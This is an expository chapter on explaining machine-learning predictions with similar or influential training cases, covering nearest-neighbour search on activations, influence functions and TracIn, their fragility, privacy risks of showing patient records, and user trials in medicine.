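Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, proposed using the trained model itself to measure how similar two cases are. According to Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, their example was a small neural network that predicted whether patients with pneumonia would die. The method computes the new patient's activation in the network's hidden layer, which lies between input and output. It then measures the straight-line distance from this activation to that of every patient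 in the training data and returns the closest.

The same idea works for a decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 65, until each patient reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Patients in the same leaf have the same answers to every question on the way there, so the tree has grouped similar cases. A single tree does not rank the patients within a leaf by similarity, but a model made of many trees can. *LeafSim* (Chizzali, 2022) defines the distance between two cases as the number of trees in which they end up in different leaves. If a past patient shares a leaf with the new one in 80 of 100 trees, the distance between them is 20.

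Caruana and colleagues thought the approach suited medicine because doctors need to understand the predictions of complex models. They also cited medical training and clinical practice in its support. A doctor who has spent years comparing patients can read three case histories without learning a new kind of chart. But Keane and Kenny note that the Caruana paper reports no user trials and no detailed results on how well the method worked.

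### Ranking patients by distance

The general procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained model on every labelled past case and store the activations of one layer.
2. Run it on the new case and take the activation of the same layer.
3. Calculate the distance from the new case to each stored case and sort the cases by it.
4. Show the nearest $k$ cases with their labels and, if known, their outcomes.

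The usual distance is the Euclidean one:

$$d(a, b) = \sqrt{\sum_{i} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $i$-th numbers in the two activations. Real layers have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the new patient's activation is (0.9, 0.2) and the hospital has stored four patients:

| Patient | Activation | Diagnosis | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.3) | Pneumonia | 0.14 |
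| B | (0.7, 0.1) | Pneumonia | 0.22 |
| D | (0.9, 0.6) | Healthy | 0.40 |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | Healthy | 1.06 |

For patient A, the distance is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2}$, or 0.14. With $k = 3$, the doctor sees A, B and D, two patients with pneumonia and one without. With $k = 2$, she would see only the two with pneumonia, and the prediction would look more reliable. The search returns $k$ cases even for a patient who resembles nobody in the database, so a tool that hides the distances can make a poor match look like a good one. A short distance also does not show that A or B influenced the prediction, meaning that the model would have predicted something else if it had been trained without them.

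A search on raw features can return different patients. Suppose the new patient is 60 years old and has a temperature of 39.0 °C. Patient A is 35 with 39.2 °C, B is 78 with 38.8 °C, C is 61 with 36.8 °C and D is 58 with 37.2 °C. Their distances from the new patient are 25.0, 18.0, 2.4 and 2.7, so the two healthy patients, C and D, come first. A gap of one year counts as much as a gap of one degree, although a degree matters far more in diagnosing pneumonia.

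Someone could correct this by hand by counting 15 years as much as one degree, which changes the order to B, A, D, C. With dozens of lab values, though, nobody knows the right weights. Using activations is appealing because the network has learned from the labels which differences matter.

The choice of distance formula can also change which of two cases is nearer. The Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences without squaring them. A fifth patient with activation (0.65, 0.45) would be nearer to the new patient than D by the Euclidean distance (0.35 against 0.40) but farther away by the Manhattan distance (0.50 against 0.40).

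Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, criticize the distance between activations for lacking a theoretical basis and instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to each class. But with the pneumonia classifier, two X-rays that both get 0.83 would be at distance zero even if one got it mostly because of hospital A's marker and the other entirely because of a cloudy lung. An earlier layer might well distinguish them.

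Olsson and colleagues' more useful idea is to report the model's local accuracy, meaning how often it was right about the most similar past cases. If a model gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.95 but misclassified six of the ten most similar past patients, the doctor has a reason to doubt the diagnosis despite its high probability. They tried this on a deliberately weak model that sorted defects in steel plates into seven types with just over 70 percent accuracy, and found cases in which the model was confident but its local accuracy was very low.

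### Weighting the features that matter

A search on raw features has one advantage, which is that a person can see what the two cases have in common. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, kept the raw features and used the black-box model to weight them. Eleven years before LIME, they fitted a similar local linear model to the black box's predictions, changing one feature of the new case at a time. They then used its coefficients as weights in the search for neighbours:

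$$d(x, q) = \sqrt{\sum_{i} |w_i|\,(x_i - q_i)^2}$$

Here $q$ is the new case, $x$ is a past one and $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. The weights are local, meaning the method recalculates them for each new case.

Nugent and Cunningham applied this to a neural network that estimates a person's blood alcohol level from weight, sex, meals, units drunk and time spent drinking. For a man who had drunk nothing, only the number of units got a non-negligible coefficient, since body weight makes no difference to someone with no alcohol in his blood. For a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, the network predicted a level of 26. The system retrieved the case of a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It then used the coefficients to explain, in two sentences, that the longer time and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's level.

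This explanation combines a past case with feature scores and words to show the reader how to interpret the differences between the two men. It can also be wrong. The system treated the 9 kg difference between these men as insignificant, but in another example, with half as much alcohol, it reported that a 5 kg difference mattered. One would expect body weight to matter more after more drinks. Weerts et al. (2019) call the weighted distance intuitive but note that nobody had tested its usefulness empirically.

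The method needs only the model's outputs and the training data. A hospital that buys a classifier from a company may have the outputs but not the training data. It could search its own archive instead, but the neighbours would not be cases the model learned from.

### Twin-systems

Keane and Kenny use the term twin-system for a neural network paired with a separate search for similar cases in the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the search uses weights from the network to find cases that explain it. They checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers that fit this definition, describing 21 different systems. Fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether the cases made a model easier to interpret.

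The same two researchers compared ways of transferring the weights. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, start from a linear model, where the contribution of feature $i$ to the output is

$$c_i = w_i x_i$$

One way to find similar cases is to compare how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction, instead of comparing the features themselves. If the model ignores a patient's height, for example, height contributes zero for everyone, so a difference in height doesn't make two patients less similar. A neural network has no single weight per feature, so saliency methods such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT estimate the contributions.

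To test a search method, Kenny and Keane measured how often the nearest neighbours' labels led to the same prediction as the network. They did this on seven sets of tabular data:

| What the search compares | Average agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Features without weights | 91.1% |
| Features with Nugent and Cunningham's local weights | 93.3% |
| Features with one set of weights for all cases (sensitivity) | 94.4% |
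| Contributions from integrated gradients | 98.7% |
| Contributions from DeepLIFT | 99.0% |

The sensitivity weights come from an older method that sets a feature to zero and averages the change in output over the training data. They did slightly better than the local weights, which take more computation.

The tests on images compared activations, which Caruana and colleagues had used, with contributions calculated for the same layer. The most similar image belonged to the class the network predicted in an average of 84.9 percent of cases with activations and 99.6 percent with contributions. In the hardest test, which used a 572-layer network to extract the features, activations reached only 70.5 percent, so in nearly three of ten cases the most similar image belonged to a different class. A doctor shown a healthy patient's image as the explanation for a diagnosis of pneumonia would be puzzled,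 though she might be right to hesitate over the diagnosis.

These figures probably overstate how well the contributions work. Kenny and Keane calculated each case's contributions to the class that the network had predicted for it, so cases with the same prediction tend to be close together almost by construction. They also removed the training cases that the network had misclassified, which raised agreement. High agreement shows that the search reproduces the network's outputs, but it doesn't show that the cases found help a person understand those outputs.

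One example shows how neighbours can help a developer. A network read a handwritten 6 as a 0. The image's three nearest neighbours in the training data looked like a 6 but were labelled "0". Seeing them makes the mistake seem reasonable and tells the developer which training images to inspect.

### Neighbours at several layers

The search usually covers one layer, and the choice of layer can change the neighbours. In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which searches at several layers and counts how many neighbours have the predicted label. With five neighbours at each of three layers, 14 of the 15 might support a diagnosis of pneumonia, or only 8 might. The method judges whether this support is unusually weak by comparing it with the support found for labelled cases outside the training data.

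Low support is a useful warning that the new case is unlike the training cases with the same label. High support is harder to interpret because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so agreement between layers is not independent evidence. If the pneumonia classifier picks up hospital A's marker in an early layer, the neighbours at every later layer may be pneumonia patients from hospital A. Kenny and Keane's results on images are another reason for caution, because this method also relies on activations.

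### Cases from the other side of the boundary

The nearest unlike neighbour is the closest case whose label differs from the prediction. In the example with four patients, it is D, who was healthy. Her first activation is identical to the new patient's and her second is higher, but the activations aren't labelled with what they represent, so the doctor would have to compare the two X-rays to find out how they differ. The difference is easier to see with handwritten digits. Kenny and Keane's system explained a 4 by showing similar 4s, and the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9. The 4 was open at the top, while a 9 is closed there.

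Another option is to choose a case with the same label that lies between the new case and the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. To convince a driver that he is over the alcohol limit, one could show him a similar man who drank less and was still over it. Nugent and Cunningham cite Doyle and others, who argue that such borderline cases are more convincing than the nearest neighbour. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, also recommend selecting cases for their usefulness as explanations.

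Selecting cases because they convince people is risky. If the classifier wrongly diagnoses pneumonia, the archive will often contain a patient with milder signs who did have it, and showing only that patient would support the error. Also showing the nearest unlike neighbour, here the most similar patient without pneumonia, gives the doctor a contrasting case to weigh.

### Searching for similar tissue

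Pathologists who are unsure about a sample look for similar images in textbooks and online. A digital slide can measure 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, while a tumour on it may be only 100 pixels across, so searching by eye takes a long time. *Similar image search for histopathology* (Hegde, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) describes SMILY, a search tool built at Google. SMILY cuts slides into patches, stores an activation for each and returns the patches closest to the one the pathologist selects.

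The network behind SMILY was trained on photographs of people, animals and objects rather than pathology images, and it makes no diagnosis. The similar cases SMILY finds are therefore evidence about the tissue and don't explain a prediction. However, the same search could run on the activations of a network that does diagnose.

Hegde and colleagues checked how often at least one of the top five results showed the same kind of tissue structure as the query, such as a nerve or an artery. For prostate samples, the rate was 62.0 percent for SMILY, 44.2 percent for an older method based on hand-designed image features, and 28.3 percent for a random choice. The true figure for SMILY may be higher, because the pathologists who annotated the slides had not marked every structure. In a further test, pathologists rated results without knowing whether they came from SMILY or from a random search. The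 average score was 62.1 percent for SMILY and 26.8 percent for the random search.

Two images can be similar in their stain, organ, cell structure or grade of cancer, and a single distance cannot serve all of these purposes at once. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, added three controls that let pathologists adjust the search without retraining the network:

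- They can crop the image, so that the search uses only one gland, for instance.
- They can mark some results as good examples. The search then starts from the average activation of those examples and ignores the original image.
- They can move a slider to ask for more or less of a concept, such as fused glands.

To build a slider, two pathologists labelled images that contained the concept, and a linear classifier learned to separate their activations from those of other images. The direction that leads most directly from one group to the other is the concept vector $V$. Moving the slider by $s$ changes the query from $q$ to

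$$q' = q + sV$$

In the example with four patients, suppose a concept has the vector (0, 1). Moving its slider to 0.5 shifts the query from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.7). Patient D is now 0.1 away and becomes the nearest neighbour. About 20 labelled images were enough to learn a direction close to the one learned from all available labels. In a blind comparison, pathologists found more of the desired concept in the adjusted results 99 percent of the time. However, a pathologist who had to guess the concept behind the "fused glands" slider also named three others, so the slider did not isolate a single concept.

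Cai and colleagues then had 12 pathologists each assess six prostate images on which earlier diagnoses had conflicted. They used SMILY with the new controls for three images and an ordinary ranked grid of results for the other three. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Question | With controls | Ordinary grid |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images for diagnosis | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort | 2.8 | 3.3 |
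| Trust in the system's capability | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Would use it in practice | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All 12 pathologists preferred the version with controls, and trust in the tool was higher with it. But Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy or in the pathologists' confidence, and they acknowledge that 72 assessments were too few to detect a small one.

When a search looked wrong, some pathologists also used the controls to crop out the feature they suspected of skewing the results, then searched again. This let them check whether the tool had made a mistake or had found something they had missed, which they could not do with a fixed list of neighbours.

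The same controls can encourage confirmation bias. Some pathologists felt reassured when each adjustment brought more images with the diagnosis they had in mind. But a pathologist who suspects a higher grade of cancer and asks for more fused glands will tend to get images of that grade, whatever the patient has. One participant worried about this, though Cai and colleagues found no sign that decisions got worse. They suggest that a tool could warn users when an adjustment has added evidence for a diagnosis they were not considering.

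### Similar histories in patient records

A patient's record contains diagnoses, drugs, lab values and notes from many dates, which makes similarity harder to define than for a single image. *Patient Similarity in Prediction Models Based on Health Data*, a 2017 review, found that 12 of 18 studies used a distance measure, most often Euclidean distance. Later work applies distances to learned representations. For example, *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases* uses the representations of a network that predicts disease activity to find the 50 nearest past patients by Manhattan distance. A doctor could then see how the disease developed in those patients and which treatments worked for them.

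Researchers can also learn the distance measure from data. *Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning for Similar Patients Retrieval From Electronic Health Records* (2025) compares the Euclidean distance with several versions of the Mahalanobis distance, which first stretches or rotates the space. Training can choose the stretching so that patients with the same label move closer together and those with different labels move apart. In the example with four patients, doubling the second number increases the distance to D, who is healthy, from 0.40 to 0.80, but the distance to B, who had pneumonia, only from 0.22 to 0.28.

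A learned representation is not always the better choice. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares a search on representations of the whole record with a simple count of shared medical concepts, the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity between two patients is the number of concepts they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one patient has pneumonia, diabetes and sepsis, and the other has pneumonia, diabetes and septic shock, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. Counting concepts from the two most recent visits led to better predictions of death and readmission than the learned representations did. The paper's explanation is that related conditions can carry very different risks. For example, sepsis and septic shock are close in meaning,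 but septic shock is much more likely to be fatal.

What counts as similar also depends on the doctor's question. *VISTA Architect* (2026) describes a search over 1,180 patients for tumour boards, where specialists meet to discuss cancer treatment. A board estimating the side effects of a drug combination needs patients whose tumours have the same genetic driver, while one deciding whether to operate after immunotherapy has failed needs patients with the same sequence of treatments. Zelina et al. (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, had three clinical experts check their similarity measure separately for contexts such as medical history, diagnosis and type of treatment.

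Several recent systems retrieve past patients before making a prediction and use them as input, so the cases are no longer strictly a post-hoc explanation. *NECA* (2026) predicts whether patients in intensive care will deteriorate. It gives its predictor four numbers that show how often similar past patients had deteriorated by certain times, which a doctor can also inspect. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) argues for going further and basing each prediction on a defined group of comparable patients. It argues that nearest neighbours in a learned space are useful for debugging but not structured enough to serve as evidence for clinicians.

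The cases on the screen may still differ from what the model received. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) shows the three nearest past hospital encounters for a patient on long-term medication, once by health records and once by heart tracings. The model receives only two averages of the retrieved representations, not the individual records. Replacing the retrieved content with random content or zeros made its predictions worse overall, so retrieval does affect them. But the paper calls the displayed encounters descriptive, because they cannot show how any one of those patients affected the prediction.

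## Do similar cases account for the prediction?

A doctor who sees three past patients next to a diagnosis may conclude that the model represents those patients much like hers, or that it made the diagnosis because it learned from them. A nearest-neighbour search supports only the first conclusion. It measures distances in the trained model, so it can also return patients who came to the hospital after training ended. Those patients can't have affected the prediction, even if their records are very close to the new one.

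To find out whether the model learned the prediction from certain patients, the developer has to estimate their influence, which is how the prediction would differ if the model had been trained without them.

### Leaving out one patient

The direct way is to delete one record, train the model again and compare the two predictions. Doing this for each of 50,000 X-rays would take 50,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided the retraining with a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They calculate how the trained weights would shift if one case counted slightly less, and how this shift would change the loss (the model's error) on the new case. For a training set of $n$ cases, leaving out case $z$ changes the loss by about

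$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{new}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradients $\nabla L$ are taken with respect to the model's weights, not the pixels as in a saliency map. $\nabla L(z)$ shows how strongly, and in which direction, the training case pulls on the weights. $\nabla L(z_{\text{new}})$ shows how the loss on the new case changes when the weights move. The Hessian, $H$, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse makes the influence larger if the shift in weights barely raises the loss on the other training cases.

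Nobody knows the new patient's true diagnosis yet, so the calculation uses the predicted one. A positive result means the model would have been less confident without the training case, as *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes for text classifiers, and a negative result means it would have been more confident.

The approximation can be close, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose the model predicts that every patient will stay 5 days, the average for its 101 training patients. One of them stayed 15 days. Removing her lowers the average by exactly 0.1 days, and the corresponding formula for the weight gives a drop of 10/101, or about 0.099 days.

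Influential cases need not resemble the new one. Koh and Liang studied a network that distinguished dogs from fish, and some of the training images that most helped it recognize a certain fish were photographs of dogs. The model represented these dogs very differently from the fish, so a nearest-neighbour search would not have returned them.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang created a fault and tried to trace it. They had records of 20,000 diabetic patients and a model that predicted whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Three of the 24 children in the data had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, leaving only one who had not, and the model then misjudged many children in the test data. For one of these errors, each of the four remaining children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's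 weights would not have revealed the fault, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

Koh and Liang also confirmed by retraining that a single training case can determine a prediction. For each of 591 correctly classified images of dogs and fish, they chose one of the 1,800 training images, made an invisible change to it and retrained the network's last layer. This reversed the prediction for 335 of the 591 images.

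Calculating influence requires a lot of computation. For a network with seven million weights, like the pneumonia classifiers that Zech and colleagues trained, the Hessian has about 49 trillion entries. Koh and Liang therefore approximate its effect on a gradient without writing it out.

### Following the training run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, don't ask what would have happened without a case. Their method, TracIn, adds up what the case did during training. Whenever a training step uses case $z$, the weights move, and the loss on the new case rises or falls a little. TracIn estimates the total fall:

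$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{new}}) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z, \theta_t)\cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{new}}, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the step size. If the step size is 0.1 and the two gradients are (1, 2) and (2, 1), their dot product is 4, so this step lowers the loss on the new case by about 0.4. In practice, Pruthi and colleagues use only a few saved copies of the model from different stages of training.

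*Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) describes one approach as measuring an example's counterfactual contribution and the other as measuring the work it actually did in training. Their results can differ, for example when a patient's X-ray is in the training data twice by mistake. Leaving out one copy hardly changes the prediction, because the model learns the same thing from the other, so each copy has almost no influence. TracIn credits both copies because both moved the weights. Occlusion has the same difficulty with the OR model for fever and cough, where removing either symptom alone doesn't change the prediction.

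TracIn is simple to compute, but it requires copies of the model saved during training, which a hospital that bought a finished classifier is unlikely to have. The ideal version also assumes that each training step uses a single case. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this assumption unrealistic because training on one case at a time would be far too slow.

The method in *TRAK* (2023) relies on a linear approximation of the model, so how well it works depends on how well that approximation fits. The paper demonstrates the method on image classifiers, on the language models BERT and mT5, and on CLIP, which handles images and text together.

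### Why the estimates can fail

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining and found a correlation of 0.86 for a neural network with only 2,616 weights. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a wider range of networks and got much less encouraging results. They measured how closely the estimates matched retraining in how they ranked the training cases, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

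On a small dataset of flower measurements, a network with one hidden layer scored 0.97 when trained with a penalty on large weights and 0.508 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Basu and colleagues attribute this partly to curvature. The formula extrapolates from the loss around the trained weights, which is less accurate in deeper networks because their loss curves more sharply.

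These figures come from a single test case, the one with the largest loss, and from the most influential sixth of the training data, so they don't reliably indicate accuracy on other tasks. But they show that a routine training setting can determine whether the estimates are accurate, and a doctor who sees a list of influential patients has no way of knowing how the developer chose that setting.

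The formula also depends on the new case, but only through that case's gradient. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* shows for a simple network that this gradient becomes more sensitive to tiny changes as the input gets larger. Two almost identical X-rays could therefore produce different lists of influential patients.

Retraining a model without a given case is also an imperfect way to check the estimates. Basu and colleagues found that even these retraining results were noisy on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and the procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

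### A different question

Another explanation for the mismatch, proposed by Bae and colleagues (2022) in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, is that the estimates approximate something other than retraining. The original formula assumes that training has found the single best set of weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that this assumption fails for modern networks, which often stop training before they reach a minimum and may have many equally good solutions. The Hessian may then have no inverse, so researchers usually replace it with the related Gauss-Newton matrix and add a small constant called damping.

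Bae and colleagues showed that this modified formula approximates the response to a different training objective:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, f_{\theta_0}(x_i)\big) + \epsilon\, L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the trained weights and $D$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the model's output on each training case has moved. To imitate leaving out case $z$, we make $\epsilon$ slightly negative, so that minimizing the objective pushes the loss on $z$ up. The other two terms keep the outputs and the weights close to what they were. The estimate thus describes how the existing model would change if someone made it forget one patient and disturbed everything else as little as possible.

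This is reasonable to want to know about a model already in use. But most people would take "the model predicts this because it learned from that patient" to mean that a model trained without her would predict something else, and the modified formula does not estimate that.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later survey, states that the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the new objective as a way to avoid their unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates against the response to this objective, not against retraining, so a method can do well by that standard and still be wrong about what retraining would do.

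*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies the damped Gauss-Newton version to language models. For these models, the natural unit is often a collection of texts rather than a single text. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) shows how to extend TracIn from single examples to datasets. It also notes that TracIn can overestimate the influence of unusual examples with very large gradients.

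Groups matter for the pneumonia classifier as well. It learned to respond to hospital A's marker from thousands of X-rays, and leaving out any one of them would change almost nothing. Each patient's influence could therefore be close to zero even though the marker raises the output considerably. Koh and Liang described this kind of problem as an open question, using the example of how all the patients from one hospital affect a model. Their formula depends on the model changing little, and removing a whole hospital's patients could change it a lot.

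### Which similarity measures pass basic tests?

If a tool shows similar cases, its designers have to choose a measure of similarity, and influence is one of the candidates. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared 14 measures on images, texts and tables. They set three minimum requirements:

- The ranking of training cases should change when random weights replace the trained ones. This is the randomization test that Adebayo and colleagues used for saliency maps.
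- The most similar case should have the label that the model predicted, which Kenny and Keane also checked.
- If a class contains several kinds of thing, the most similar case should be of the same kind. A frog is a poor reason for calling a cat an animal.

The percentages show how often the top case met the requirement, averaged over the experiments:

| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same kind within the class |
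|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 61.5% | 64.4% |
| Distance between last-layer activations | Yes | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Angle between activations of all layers | Not reliably | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Influence function, adjusted for length | Yes | 77.9% | 65.9% |
| Product of gradients | Yes | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Angle between gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75.3% |

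Only the angle between gradients did well on everything, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Influence functions did badly because they kept returning the same few training cases, which had extremely large gradients, whatever the new case was. Suppose the new case has the gradient (1, 0) and two training cases have (1, 0.1) and (5, 20). Multiplying the gradients gives 1 and 5, so the second training case ranks first, although its gradient points in a very different direction from the new case's. The cosine of the angle ignores length and is 0.995 for the first training case and 0.24 for the second, which reverses the order.

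The two requirements about labels measure plausibility, as Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge. A training image of a dog that helped a network recognize a fish fails the same-class test, even if the influence estimate is accurate. The low scores are a good reason not to present influential cases as similar ones, but they don't show that the influence estimates are wrong.

The winner's 99.6 percent is also less impressive than it looks, because a case's gradient depends on its label. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a simple linear classifier, this favours training cases with the predicted label. The 75.3 percent is more informative, because the label-dependent part of the formula did no better than chance at finding cases of the same kind within a class.

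### What the patient's record leaves out

Even a well-chosen case doesn't show which shared feature made it similar, so hospital A's marker can go unnoticed. The developer can check whether the marker matters by painting over it on the new X-ray and repeating the search. If the neighbours all came from hospital A before and now come from both hospitals, the marker accounted for much of the similarity.

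A reader can't tell from a single record how typical it is. The three readmitted children in Koh and Liang's reduced dataset were real cases, but 21 of the 24 children in the full data were not readmitted. A doctor who saw only one of the three would get the wrong idea about children in general.

The label may also be wrong. To test whether influence helps find such errors, Koh and Liang reversed the spam or non-spam labels on 10 percent of 4,147 emails. They ranked each email by its influence on the model's prediction for that same email, then checked the most influential first. This repaired the data faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first or checking at random. A hospital could rank its records the same way to decide which diagnoses a specialist should review before the records appear as explanations.

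### Adjusting the similar case

In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing differences with a method from property valuation. An appraiser values a house by taking the price of a similar one and adjusting it for every difference, such as a smaller living area or a better location. Here the model determines the adjustments. The method builds a path of hypothetical houses from the similar house to the one in question, and training fits the prices along this path to the model's predictions. Training also penalizes paths that change many attributes at once, change the same one twice, reverse direction or take very uneven steps.

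In an example from their interface, a similar house sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800, improving its condition adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from the city centre adds $44,800, for an adjusted price of about $570,700. A user shown only the similar house would not see that 0.05 miles, or about 80 metres, can be worth so much. With the adjustments, the user can ask whether the model has learned something strange or the path misrepresents the model.

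A weakness of the example is that two adjusted houses together give an estimate of $620,200, while the model predicted $504,600. Part of the gap arises because the adjustments start from the houses' real sale prices rather than the model's predictions for them.

On average, though, the step-by-step adjustments came closer to the model's predictions than three simpler formats: similar houses alone, houses with a linear regression, and houses with straight-line adjustments. This was to be expected, since training minimizes the difference from those predictions. In an experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries with one of the four formats. Those given step-by-step adjustments made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges. The other formats did not differ from one another. Errors fell when people saw two similar cases instead of one, but rose again between three and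 four.

The participants estimated real prices and salaries, so the experiment shows that the adjustments helped them with the task, but doesn't show that they understood the model better. Some users in an earlier round found the table overwhelming. Five property professionals liked changing one attribute at a time, but one objected that the houses along the path had never been on the market, so nobody knew what they would sell for.

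The method also needs named attributes. It could explain how age or oxygen level makes one patient's predicted risk differ from another's, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using it on such risk scores. But an X-ray has no named attribute for the marker, so the path could not include it. The adjustments also compare the model's outputs for only two inputs, and would work equally well with a house that was never in the training data, so they don't show that the model learned anything from the similar case.

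### Patients who can be recognized

A saliency map shows the doctor numbers about her own patient, whereas a similar case shows her another person's record. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, studied what an attacker could learn about the people in the training data from a model's explanations. In one type of attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a certain person was in that data. If the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

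Influential cases make this attack easy, because a training case is often among the most influential for its own prediction. An attacker who submits someone's record and gets it back as the explanation knows that the person was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues went further and tried to recover the whole training set. Random queries soon stopped returning new records, because a few unusual ones, especially mislabelled ones, influenced most predictions. The researchers then chose inputs for which the records they already had would not be influential. When the data had many features, they recovered almost all of it.

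They worked mainly with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and assumed that the attacker could submit any input. A doctor who searches her own hospital's archive may be entitled to see the records anyway, so the danger is greater for a tool that patients or other companies can query.

The risk is also uneven. Unusual patients tend to have more influence on a model, so their records are shown more often as explanations, and Shokri and colleagues found that members of minorities were at high risk of exposure. Withholding those records would protect these patients, but others like them would then get worse explanations. Attacks based on LIME and SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues suspect this is because both methods query the model on unnatural inputs, which may also make their explanations less accurate. They expect that safer explanations will generally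 be worse.

A hospital could show invented patients instead of real ones. If it runs an invented record through the model, it can measure the distance to the new patient as it would for a real record, so the doctor can still see what the model treats as similar. But the invented patient has no actual outcome, and the model can't have learned from the record because it was not in the training data.

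Removing identifying details from a real record keeps its outcome, but the edited record is no longer the one the search compared. If the tool blurs part of an X-ray or changes a patient's age, it should compute the distance again, because even small edits can move a case in representation space. Koh and Liang made invisibly small pixel changes to training images, which shifted the activations about as far as a typical image lies from the centre of its class. They chose those changes to have a large effect, so ordinary edits should cause smaller shifts. Editing may do more harm by hiding information from the doctor. If a careful hospital deleted its own name from the records and painted over the scanner's marker, she could not see from the screen that all three similar patients came from hospital A.

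## Do the three kinds of explanation help people decide better?

A doctor who sees that all three similar patients came from hospital A might become suspicious of the diagnosis or accept it anyway. Researchers study this in trials where people make decisions using a model's advice and different explanations of it. These trials measure whether explanations are useful, not whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. It would do very well in these trials because people could learn from the highlights when to reject its advice.

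### What a trial has to compare

To measure the effect of an explanation, a trial should test people on their own, with the model's advice, and with the advice plus an explanation. Without the advice-only condition, the measured effect of the explanation includes the effect of the advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review of studies with clinicians, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also had a SmoothGrad map. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the remaining 0.8 could be due to chance.

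A trial also has to separate the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of cases with right advice, a person's overall accuracy is

$$A = p\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $A_{\text{right}}$ and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ are her accuracy on the two groups of cases. Suppose an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive. It raises $A_{\text{right}}$ from 85 to 95 percent and lowers $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from 40 to 25 percent. With a model that is right 80 percent of the time, overall accuracy rises from 76 to 81 percent, and the explanation looks like a success. With a model that is right half the time, accuracy falls from 62.5 to 60 percent. The explanation increases over-reliance equally in both cases.

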